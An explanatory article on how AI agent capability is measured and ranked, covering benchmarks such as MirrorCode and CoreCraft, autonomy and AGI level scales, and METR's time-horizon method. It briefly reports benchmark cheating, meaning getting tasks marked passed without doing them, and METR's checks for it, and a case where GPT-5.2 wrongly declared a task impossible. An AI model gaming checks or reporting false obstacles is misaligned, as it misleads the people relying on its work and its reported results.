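# Have AI agents reached the top of their capability? How agentic competence is ranked and measured

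## What it could mean for AI agents to have reached the top

An AI agent is an AI model that works toward a goal over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser, with little help from a person. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent can work on a software project overnight, writing code, running it and fixing errors, and have a working program by morning. Companies and research groups regularly publish scores for agents, and people often summarize the scores by calling a model "top end" or saying that agents have reached the top.

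The claim that AI agents have reached the top can mean four different things. It can mean that an agent runs on the *best available model*, that it has earned *full marks on a test*, or that it has reached the *highest named level* on a published scale of ability. It can also mean that agents have reached a *limit of progress* and are about as good as they are going to get. Each claim needs its own kind of evidence, and it is easy to mistake evidence for one claim for proof of another.

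Even the word "agent" has no standard definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, quote OpenAI, which defines agents by what they achieve ("systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf"), and Anthropic, which defines them by whether the model directs its own process and tool use. A program that runs a language model inside a fixed script might meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's. The systems that testers usually measure meet both.

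### One task, from instruction to marking

Gotree is a bioinformatics toolkit with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code. The research group Epoch AI and METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made it one of 25 target programs in a benchmark called MirrorCode. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, marked in a fixed way, that people use to compare models.

The agent must write a new program that behaves exactly like gotree without seeing gotree's source code. It gets the documentation, some example tests and a copy of gotree that it can run with any command but cannot read. It has no internet access, so it cannot look up the original code.

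A language model on its own only produces text. The *scaffold* is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it in a sealed-off computer environment and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. Epoch AI's scaffold for MirrorCode is deliberately simple, with a command line, a text editor, and tools for running the visible tests and submitting the finished work. Long jobs produce more text than the model can take in at once, so the scaffold also condenses the record of earlier steps.

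To mark the work, software copies the agent's code to a separate environment without the original gotree, runs it on the test cases and compares each output with the original's. The program passes only if it matches the original on every test. The agent never sees some of the tests while it works (about a third, on average across the benchmark), so a program that merely stores the known answers will fail.

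According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* page, Claude Opus 4.7, a model from Anthropic, rebuilt gotree in 14 hours at a cost of $251. The best attempts at gotree passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests and missed one edge case in an obscure command for editing dates, which is a fail under the benchmark's rule. Epoch AI calls this near-perfect, which seems fair, but "AI can rebuild gotree" and "no AI has passed the gotree task" could then both be defensible claims. Gotree is also open source, so the model had probably seen the original code in training. Epoch AI's checks suggest that memorisation does not dominate the benchmark's results, though they cannot rule out some contribution.

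Other agent benchmarks have similar parts. *Think Fast* (2026) describes the tasks in HCAST, a METR benchmark, as an instruction, a Linux environment containing the necessary files, and a scoring function. HCAST also has a *human baseline*, meaning the measured time or score of people who attempt the same task as the model. METR got its figures from 563 attempts by 140 skilled people. MirrorCode has no comparable baseline for gotree. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, a range wide enough to make a measurement worthwhile. Baselines let testers express a model's ability as a length of human work, the "time horizon" for which METR is best known.

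Gotree is close to a pure *checkable task*, because software can mark the result automatically and quickly. A *judgement task* has no clear, fast feedback, and experts have to assess the result. METR recently gave models a judgement task: they had to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers then scored. The staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Much paid work is more like designing an evaluation than rebuilding gotree, because goals shift during the work, other people get involved, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether the job was done well.

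### Four claims and the evidence for each

Calling an agent the *best available model* means that it outperforms its rivals. To establish this, testers would run every serious competitor on the same tasks, with comparable scaffolds and budgets, and find a lead too large to be due to chance. The claim is false if a rival reliably scores higher, and unproven if the lead could be due to chance. For example, TechCentral's *AI Barometer* (2026) treated 59.1% against 55% on a software-repair benchmark as a statistical tie.

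Which model ranks first can depend on the test. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a coding benchmark, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. On AutomationBench, which covers business workflows, Gemini 4 Carbon led Fable 5.2 by 53.9% to 51.4%, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reported. So it is often safer to talk about the *frontier*, the best performance any known model has shown by a given date, than to name one leading model. Several companies' models can be at the frontier at once because each may lead on a different test.

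*Full marks on a test* is a narrower claim, about one set of tasks. The evidence for it is a score close to the highest attainable, which may be well below 100%. For example, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, an older exam-style benchmark, contain errors, so an honest model cannot score much above 93%. Sound tasks that the model still fails would refute the claim, as would evidence of *cheating*, which in this field means getting a task marked as passed without doing what it asks.

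When the best models all score that high, the test has reached *saturation*. It still shows that the models can do at least this much, but it no longer separates them or puts an upper limit on their ability. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses "stagnation", rather than saturation, for a test on which the top models tie well below the ceiling. Matching human performance does not saturate a test either, according to the same paper, because models can pass the human baseline and still differ measurably from one another.

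A claim that agents have reached the *highest named level* is judged against the wording of a scale. Such a scale names and describes each level, perhaps from a tool that needs constant supervision to a system that does a whole job. Establishing the claim requires showing that the model meets every clause of the top description, across the range of work it covers. Failing one essential clause is enough to refute the claim. In practice, people tend to argue about what the clauses mean. "Does the work of an employee" doesn't specify which employee, over what period or with how many mistakes, so two careful people could disagree about the same results. The top level is also only the highest one the scale's designers described, and it may be far below the limit of what is possible.

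The claim that agents have reached a *limit of progress* is by far the hardest to establish, because it concerns models that do not exist yet. Good evidence would be several generations of new models, built with more computing power and effort, that fail to improve on tests where much higher scores are still possible. An explanation of what is holding them back would also help a lot. Flat scores on a saturated test are not evidence of a limit, because they have no room to rise. One later model that does clearly better would refute the claim.

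Current evidence suggests that AI agents have not reached a limit, at least on work that can be checked. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, updated the organisation's measurements with longer tasks in November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models could finish work that takes a person about a week, and that the length of task they could manage was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

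### Why none of these implies another

A model can rank first and still fail many tasks. In MirrorCode's first published results, Claude Opus 4.7 came top with 56%, but every model failed the most complex programs, The Decoder reported. Top-ranked models can fall even further short on real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own offices. None met the standard Epoch AI set for an employee, not even the two at the top of its capability index, which gives each model a single number fitted to scores on many tests. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that agents working alone inside the company completed 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March.

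Models can keep improving rapidly after one of them gets a perfect score on a benchmark. *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) reports that in December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 100% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, but only 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released the following September, scored 95% on the same puzzles, according to Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*. The AIME results could not be used to identify a single best model, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100% when it could run code.

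An agent could reach the top named level without reaching the top in the other senses, or the reverse. Two models could both meet the description of the top level even though one works far more reliably, and a better model could arrive a month later. Progress could also stop early, with every model stuck below the top level and well short of full marks on the harder tests. There would still be a best available model, but it would not be very good.

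### Which models lead in December 2026

The leading models open to the public are recent releases from three American companies. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as released on 9 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on 10 November, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Fable 5.2 overtook Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely cited combined score, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are the top two models on Epoch AI's index. Users do not always follow the rankings. In *AI #197*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model but continued to use mostly the older Claude Opus 5.5.

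The laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that a METR investigation published on 5 November described three such models, which Anthropic had finished training between July and October and was using internally. Public rankings can therefore identify only the best available model, which may not be the best in existence.

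### Who needs the answer

Forecasters extrapolate from trends in AI capability, and those trends influence large investments. An Indian Express profile of METR described investors studying the group's time-horizon chart for signs that the AI boom is slowing down or speeding up, while companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips. A forecaster who mistakes a saturated test for a limit on progress will predict a slowdown that reflects only the test. The opposite mistake is to assume that because agents can complete longer checkable tasks, they will improve as quickly at all work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that influential forecasts make roughly this mistake, because data from inside OpenAI and Google show agents handling much shorter stretches of real, messy work than the charts imply.

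*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) points out that many AI developers have committed to choosing their safety precautions according to measured capabilities. How models rank against each other makes little difference to these commitments. To justify lighter precautions, a developer has to show what a model *cannot* do, and a saturated test cannot provide the upper bound this requires.

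Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) examined whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. Such questions are hard to settle. When METR (2026) reviewed the part of an earlier Anthropic risk report that dealt with automated research, it found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the sample size and framing of a survey on how people used the model. The answer also depends on how the threshold is worded, and METR said that its Opus 5.5 tests were not meant to verify whether the model had crossed any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. After the November investigation, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra compared the findings with Anthropic's safety policy and thought that the company had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Mowshowitz, again writing as thezvi, reproduced the comment in *AI R&D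 Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

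## Ranking agents by named levels

Testers who use a scale of named levels place an agent at the highest level whose description it meets. This format is familiar from self-driving cars, which the engineering association SAE International grades from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (able to drive itself anywhere). Researchers and companies have since written similar scales for AI agents, some for skill and others for independence from human supervision.

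Named levels have advantages over rankings. The top level is fixed, so whether an agent has reached it does not depend on which rivals exist, and it can stay empty for years. Levels can also show what kind of failure remains. A manager who hears that an agent scores 61% knows only how often it fails. The manager has a much clearer idea of which work to check after also hearing that the agent handles software tools well but misses what customers leave unsaid.

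### Surge AI's hierarchy of skills

Surge AI, a company that builds training environments and benchmarks for AI developers, has published a scale of agent skill based on how agents fail. In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested models in CoreCraft, a fictional online retailer of computer parts. The agent plays a customer-support worker and uses tools to search and edit the shop's records of customers, products, orders and support tickets.

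People with customer-support experience wrote the 150 tasks. An easy one asks how many refunds there were in July 2025. A harder one asks why the parts in a customer's order are incompatible and what the cheapest fix would be. Agents could make as many tool calls as they needed, and a language model marked each result against criteria that people had written. Expert evaluators then sorted the failed attempts by what had gone wrong, which produced five levels:

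1. *Tool use* is calling the right tool with the right inputs. One task asked for gold- and platinum-tier customers with urgent tickets, and Amazon's Nova 1 Pro searched for tickets from a customer whose ID was "gold".
2. *Planning* is breaking a job into steps and doing them in a workable order. To list the buyers of a recalled motherboard, an agent had to look up the product's ID and then search the orders. Nova 1 Pro and Mistral Medium skipped the lookup and entered the product's name where the ID belonged.
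3. *Adaptability* is changing the plan when a step fails. A customer asked about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", which the database spelled "VortexLabs". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max got no results and reported that the shop did not carry the cards, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried other searches.
4. *Groundedness* is sticking to the facts of the current situation. The instructions gave the date as 15 September 2025, but when Kimi K2 Turbo had to find orders from late August it searched August 2024, then labelled the results 2025.
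5. *Common-sense reasoning* is working out what the instructions leave unsaid. GPT-5 had to find tickets that belonged under "returns". One customer wanted a refund and mentioned that the package had arrived a few hours earlier, which makes it a return. GPT-5 retrieved the ticket but left it off the list.

The study covered 12 models from seven companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best, completing 61% of the tasks. GPT-5 scored 57%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 40%, up from 19% for its predecessor, and Amazon's Nova 2 Pro scored 27%, up from 4%.

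Ritchie and colleagues report that weaker models failed mostly at tool use and planning, and stronger ones mostly at groundedness and common sense. They leave a count of the failures at each level to future work, so the pattern rests on the evaluators' reading of the transcripts. The top level, common sense, is also the vaguest. In an earlier blog post on the same tasks, Surge AI acknowledged that it has no clear definition yet, although people can tell when it is lacking. This weakens one of the main attractions of a named scale, because nobody can say how much common sense an agent would need to reach the top.

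Models have improved a lot since then, at least on a related benchmark. In February 2026 Surge AI released new tasks in a larger version of CoreCraft, with more than 2,500 records and 23 tools. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) counts a task as passed only if the agent meets every marking criterion. GPT-5.2 solved about 30% of the new tasks at high effort, the same setting at which it had scored 61% on the original ones, and Surge AI reported that only GPT-5.2 at maximum effort scored above 40%. By late November, Gemini 4 Carbon led Surge AI's *Benchmarks* page with 80.5%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Neon with 77.4% each.

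Some of this gain could come from practice on similar tasks. When Surge AI trained GLM 4.6, an open model, on 1,000 CoreCraft tasks, the model's score on unseen CoreCraft tasks rose from 25% to 37%. Its score on Toolathlon, a benchmark spanning 32 quite different applications, also rose, from 19% to 26%, so what it learned was not limited to CoreCraft's simulated shop. Gemini 4 Carbon still fails about a fifth of the tasks, but the leaderboard doesn't break results down by level, so it doesn't show whether those failures are mostly lapses of common sense or something more basic.

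### Do the levels form a ladder?

Most people will assume that an agent at level 4 has also mastered levels 1 to 3. In the 1940s, the sociologist Louis Guttman worked out a test for whether a scale is cumulative, meaning that passing any level implies passing all the lower ones. Such scales are now often called Guttman scales. Running distances are an example, since nearly everyone who can run a marathon can also run ten kilometres. If a scale is cumulative, you can work out an agent's whole record from the highest level it has passed. Otherwise, two agents with the same label could have quite different weaknesses.

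The table below applies the idea to five models, using Surge AI's published descriptions. "Pass" means the model was broadly proficient, and a dash means the descriptions do not give enough information to tell.

| Model | Tool use | Planning | Adaptability | Groundedness | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | fail | fail | – | – | – |
| Qwen3-Max | pass | pass | fail | – | – |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | pass | pass | pass | fail | – |
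| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| GPT-5 | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail |

The levels look like a ladder because no model fails one and then passes a higher one, but exceptions could turn up in the six dashes. An agent that gets its first search wrong never reaches the step of interpreting a customer's message, and Ritchie and colleagues note that weaker models rarely got to the point where common sense was the main obstacle. GPT-4o might be good at recognising a return. Testers could check by giving it the tickets directly and asking which ones were returns, so that it didn't need any tools.

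The result also depends on the pass mark. Surge AI calls the hierarchy "only a first approximation" and concedes that the levels overlap, and that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still occasionally fumble basic tool use. If a pass required a spotless record, both models would fail level 1 while passing some higher levels. Guttman measured how closely results fit a ladder with a "coefficient of reproducibility":

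reproducibility = 1 − (results that break the pattern ÷ all results)

Changing those two entries from pass to fail creates two exceptions. If the dashes count as fails, the coefficient is 1 − 2/25 = 0.92. If they are left out, it is 1 − 2/19 = 0.89. The conventional minimum for a cumulative scale is 0.90, so whether the table qualifies depends on how one counts tests that nobody ran. Five models are far too few for a serious analysis, but a larger table with similar gaps would have the same problem.

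Individual failures on the newer CoreCraft tasks are evidence against a strict ladder of levels. Surge AI describes a task in which GPT-5.2 had to find the shop's most popular motherboard with a search tool that returned at most ten orders at a time. GPT-5.2 said the count was impossible and suggested asking another employee for a report, while Claude Opus 4.6 got around the limit by searching one date range after another. On a different task, GPT-5.2 correctly looked up a delivery date, whereas Gemini 3 Flash guessed the date from a shipment number and wrongly refused a return. GPT-5.2 therefore failed at adaptability (level 3) on one task but succeeded at groundedness (level 4) on another. Claude Opus 4.6 also had lapses, such as searching the shop's help articles six times with phrases too specific to match anything, when the word "fan" would have found the right guide.

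These are single episodes, and a model can be proficient at a skill and still occasionally get it wrong. But they suggest that the hierarchy works better as a checklist than as a way to measure ability, which is roughly how Surge recommends using it.

Some designers make their scales cumulative. In *ADEPTS*, a framework from Meta, D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues (2025) place an agent at a tier only if it scores well on that tier and every tier below it. One of their scales concerns the kinds of instruction an agent can follow. Tier 2 is a picture or other example of the desired result, and tier 3 is open-ended language. An agent that followed written instructions flawlessly but could not work from a picture would stay at tier 1. The rule makes the label trustworthy but hides what such an agent can do. Lassiter and Bent avoid this problem by treating agency as five separate dimensions, including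 autonomy, learning and the ability to stay consistent over time, so a system can be strong on one and weak on another.

### Levels of independence

Other scales rank agents by how much they do without a person, which is easy to confuse with skill. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels by the user's role. They illustrate every level with the same agent, whose abilities don't change, and the same request, for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy.

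At level 1 the user is an *operator*, who plans the research and asks the agent for help such as search suggestions or summaries. At level 2 the user is a *collaborator*, who divides the work with the agent and can edit the agent's part or take it over. At level 3 the user is a *consultant*. The agent does the planning and most of the work but asks the user for preferences and feedback. At level 4 the user is an *approver*, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck or needs a password or permission for a consequential step. At level 5 the user is an *observer*, who can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch but has no other control.

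Feng and colleagues argue that developers choose an agent's level, so it need not follow from what the agent can do. A highly capable agent operates at a low level if its developers make it check with the user before each action. A much simpler agent can run unsupervised if its task is narrow enough. They also propose a way of measuring the level, which they call an assisted evaluation:

1. Testers choose a set of tasks and a success threshold, then run the agent with no help. If it reaches the threshold, it is at level 5.
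2. If it falls short, they run it again with a user who gives only level 4 help, such as approving or rejecting actions.
3. They add more help in each further round, first advice and feedback, then shared work, then full direction, until the agent reaches the threshold.
4. They use a log of what the user did in the successful round to assign the level.

A level 1 agent would need five rounds, so testers can save money by starting at the level they expect and moving up or down from there.

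Suppose an agent completes 55% of the tasks alone, 70% with approvals and 85% with advice. With a threshold of 80% it is at level 3, but with 65% it is at level 4. Easier tasks would also raise its level. A level from an assisted evaluation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the tasks and the threshold. The procedure also conflicts somewhat with the idea that autonomy is a design choice, because the least help an agent needs depends heavily on how capable it is.

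Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) address this with two scales in *Separating Capability from Permission*. Writing at ExxonMobil, which uses AI agents in its own operations, they give each system a capability level from C1 to C5 for what it can do, and a permission level from A1 to A5 for what the company allows it to do. The capability level limits the permission level. Reviewers start at the highest permission level this allows and lower it one step at a time until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the company should redesign the system instead of deploying it.

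| Level | User's role (Feng and colleagues) | Capability comparable to (Zheng and colleagues) | Permitted human role (Zheng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Model or tool | "Hands on": carries out the task, calling the agent when needed |
| 2 | Collaborator | Helper or adviser | "Instructions on": asks for advice, then acts |
| 3 | Consultant | Junior operator | "Eyes on": supervises the agent's actions |
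| 4 | Approver | Senior operator | "Mind on": sets goals and limits in advance |
| 5 | Observer | Plant manager | "Mind off": sets policy only |

Zheng and colleagues describe two systems that ExxonMobil runs one level below what they are capable of. One finds gaps in drilling-sensor data, diagnoses the cause and launches repairs. It counts as C4 because it can pursue a goal through several steps, although each agent inside it is only C3. The company limits it to A3 permission because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. The other system answers engineers' questions about oil wells. It is a C3 system limited to A2 permission, which means that it gives advice and people act on it. One reason for the limit is that nobody can undo a bad equipment choice once the equipment is down the well.

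So how companies use agents is a poor guide to what the agents can do. A firm may closely supervise very capable agents, or let agents run unattended because it has given them only simple work. The distinction also matters for the thresholds in AI labs' safety rules, since Feng and colleagues point out that an agent needing one click of approval can be about as risky as one needing none.

Zheng and colleagues place some advanced coding tools at C4 on the capability scale. The top level, C5, means running a whole operation, such as a supply chain, over long periods, and they consider it debatable how many systems do that today.

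### Levels of general intelligence

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, usually means an AI that can handle roughly the range of mental work people can. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a grid that rates a system's breadth and performance separately. Breadth is either narrow or general. Performance runs from "emerging", about the level of an unskilled person, through "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso", which match the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, to "superhuman", better than everyone. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, for example, was strong but narrow. To rank as competent AGI, a system must match a typical skilled person across most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including planning and judging its own work.

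According to Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, the 2025 update of the paper still placed the leading systems at emerging AGI. Human percentiles depend on the conditions under which people are tested. A reader replied to Todd that a mathematician is far more capable with pencil and paper than without, and more capable still with mathematical software, so testers have to decide which tools the humans in the comparison can use.

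Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had shown its staff its own five-stage scale of progress towards AGI: chatbots, "reasoners" that solve problems like a highly educated person, agents that act for users over days, "innovators" that help with invention, and finally AI that can do the work of an entire organisation. Progress since then has not neatly followed that order. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. The company said an internal model had generated the proof, which would be work for an innovator. Two months later GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's leading public agent, scored 9.2% on the professional tax assignments on Surge AI's leaderboard. These are different models, so the comparison is only suggestive, but even a correct proof would not show that OpenAI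 had completed the agent stage.

Job titles define the top level more concretely. Surge's coding benchmark "sudo L7" is named after the grades that technology companies give engineers, where L3 is a junior post and L7 a very senior one. Its 60 tasks test whether agents can choose a sound design, spot hidden risks and recognise when correct code should still not be released. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 52.2% in November 2026. No employer would promote an engineer who made senior decisions well only half the time, so it would be a stretch to equate that score with half an L7 engineer.

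### Declarations that AGI has arrived

The best-argued claim that AGI is already here appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, written by Eddy Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work across philosophy, data science, linguistics and AI. According to Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, they define general intelligence as breadth plus depth, without requiring it to be perfect or universal, and think machines have reached human level by that standard. The definition has some appeal, because no human is good at everything either. But an agent could meet it and still fail a large share of ordinary office tasks.

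Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, replied that doing well on individual, often well-known tasks is different from being generally intelligent. *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026) sets out Capraro's three objections to claims that AGI has arrived. The claims replace an older definition, based on robustness, generalisation and reliability, with benchmark scores. They equate benchmark success with the ability to handle new situations. They also ignore that two systems can produce the same answer in completely different ways.

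The point about different routes matters for theories of intelligence but much less for ranking agents, since an employer mostly cares whether the work is right. The point about new situations is easier to test, and evidence since February has weakened it. ARC-AGI-3 puts agents in unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, so they must discover both the goal and the rules. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the benchmark's levels, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The benchmark's organisers caution that even a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. The strongest objection is about reliability, which was part of what people originally wanted from AGI.

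Company leaders have been less careful about definitions. Shortly after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and noted that OpenAI had trained the model on Nvidia hardware, according to Free Press Journal's *'AGI Has Arrived'*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society points out that neither of them gave a definition, a test or a threshold, and that the proposed Navier–Stokes proof came from a different, more capable model, so it cannot be credited to GPT-6 Astra. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, observes that the term began in technical papers and its meaning has since become looser.

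The most useful reply to such declarations comes from Todd, who asks for the definition and then checks whether current systems meet it. Writing before GPT-6, Todd checked four prominent definitions and concluded that AI met none of them. OpenAI's definition, for example, requires systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, but employers at the time preferred AI for almost no jobs. Some of Todd's evidence is now out of date. The essay described agents as worse than almost everyone at managing anything that takes more than a couple of days, but recent models can finish software tasks that take a person about a week. The method still works, and anyone can repeat it with newer models.

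An announcement that AGI has arrived may have little to do with the top of a scale, even when it uses a clear definition. The consultancy Forrester announced in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that GPT-6 Astra met a definition of AGI that Forrester had published 13 months earlier. Forrester calls this stage "competent AGI", the lowest of four.

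## Ranking agents by the length of task they complete

METR ranks agents on a continuous scale, called the *time horizon*, rather than sorting them into named levels. An agent's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long the task takes a human expert, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed at a given rate, usually 50% or 80%. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing a typical two-hour task, a better chance at shorter tasks and a worse chance at longer ones.

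### Why METR measures tasks in human time

An hour of an expert's work is easier to picture than a percentage score. Task length also seems to track what agents find difficult. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which announced the method, reports that agents often have the skills and knowledge for each step but struggle to string many together.

Human time also allows comparisons between models released years apart. As Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) point out in the full paper on the method, individual benchmarks saturate so quickly that they can't compare models of vastly different ability. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, would fail almost everything on a modern agent test, and a modern agent would pass almost everything that GPT-2 could attempt. METR's original tasks ran from one second to about 30 hours, so both models fit on the same chart. Lee gives METR's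 estimates for five later models:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

Marcus argues in *The latest AI scaling graph* that the time people need for a task is a flawed measure of its difficulty. One of METR's tasks, writing a program that matches payments across time zones and currencies, took human experts an average of 23 hours 37 minutes. The specification is 3,000 words long and full of special cases, so much of that time could go on work that is slow for a person but quick for a machine.

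On METR's own tasks, however, human time predicts AI success well. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found a strong overall relationship, except among tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, which were all about equally hard for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, which is one reason to doubt that the horizon is a true scale of ability.

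### How METR calculates a time horizon

The first version of the test had 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Another seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that each take an expert about eight hours. METR wrote the remaining 66, which are single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, because models from before 2023 could do little else.

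One of the very short tasks is to pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and write a script that does it. An eight-hour task is to rewrite part of a program for testing trading strategies so that it runs on a graphics chip, aiming to make it 30 times faster.

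METR measures how long each task takes by paying professionals to attempt it as quickly as they can, with the same instructions and generally the same tools as the agents. Typically about four people try each task. METR ignores failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes of one hour and four hours give two hours, where an ordinary average would give two and a half. In the later version, 29% of the 228 tasks had no usable human times, often because too few people succeeded, so METR used an expert's estimate for those.

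METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how staff then test the model. They first try it on a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold and fix any spurious failures. They then run it six times on every task in the main set, each time from scratch and with a limit on time and text. Repeating the runs is useful because the same agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time.

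METR then checks the runs for cheating. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff flag others by hand, and several people review each flagged run before METR decides its score. METR also checks whether the agent had enough budget to finish. In theory the runs take about a day, but broken infrastructure and faulty tasks usually stretch the whole process to a week or two.

METR now has a long list of passes and failures on tasks of known length. It fits a logistic curve to them, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% to near 0% as the tasks get longer:

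P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

In this formula, *t* is the human time for the task and *h* is the model's 50% horizon. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the part inside the outer brackets is zero, and σ(0) is 50%. Because the formula uses logarithms, every doubling in length counts equally, whether from one minute to two or from one hour to two. The slope β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. *h* and β take the values that best fit the results. METR gives less weight to each task from a large family, so that a dozen variations on a crossword puzzle can't dominate the estimate.

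### A worked example

Take Claude Opus 4.6, with its 50% horizon of 12 hours. Its 80% horizon was about 70 minutes. Those two numbers are enough to recover the slope. The function σ(x) equals 80% when x is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.386. Twelve hours is 720 minutes, so:

β = 1.386 ÷ log₂(720 ÷ 70) = 1.386 ÷ 3.36 ≈ 0.41

With this slope, each doubling in task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. The curve predicts that the model will pass 66% of four-hour tasks, 40% of 24-hour tasks and 30% of 48-hour tasks. The curve falls gradually, so a model can pass a fair number of tasks far beyond its horizon and still fail some very short ones.

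The measured horizon therefore depends heavily on the pass mark. If the curve held at higher success rates, the same model's 99% horizon would be 19 seconds. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that 50% is a low bar, that reliability has always been the main weakness of generative AI, and that nobody has the data at 95% or 99%. METR agrees that the data is lacking. An accurate 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so METR expects the same at higher levels. This supports claims about how quickly agents are improving, but it is not much help to someone who needs a task done correctly every time.

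### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simpler model, in which an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of human task time. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon is the half-life:

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

An agent that passes half of the 12-hour tasks would pass a quarter of the 24-hour tasks, because a 24-hour task spans two half-lives. The model has only one parameter for each agent, which fixes the ratio between the agent's horizons. If *h* is the 50% horizon and *t* is the 80% horizon, solving 2^(−t/h) = 0.8 gives *t* ≈ 0.32*h*, so the 80% horizon should always be about a third of the 50% one. For Claude Opus 4.6 that would be nearly four hours, over three times the 70 minutes from METR's curve.

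| Task length | METR's curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.9% |
| 70 minutes | 80% | 93% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 79% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% | 25% |
| 48 hours | 30% | 6% |

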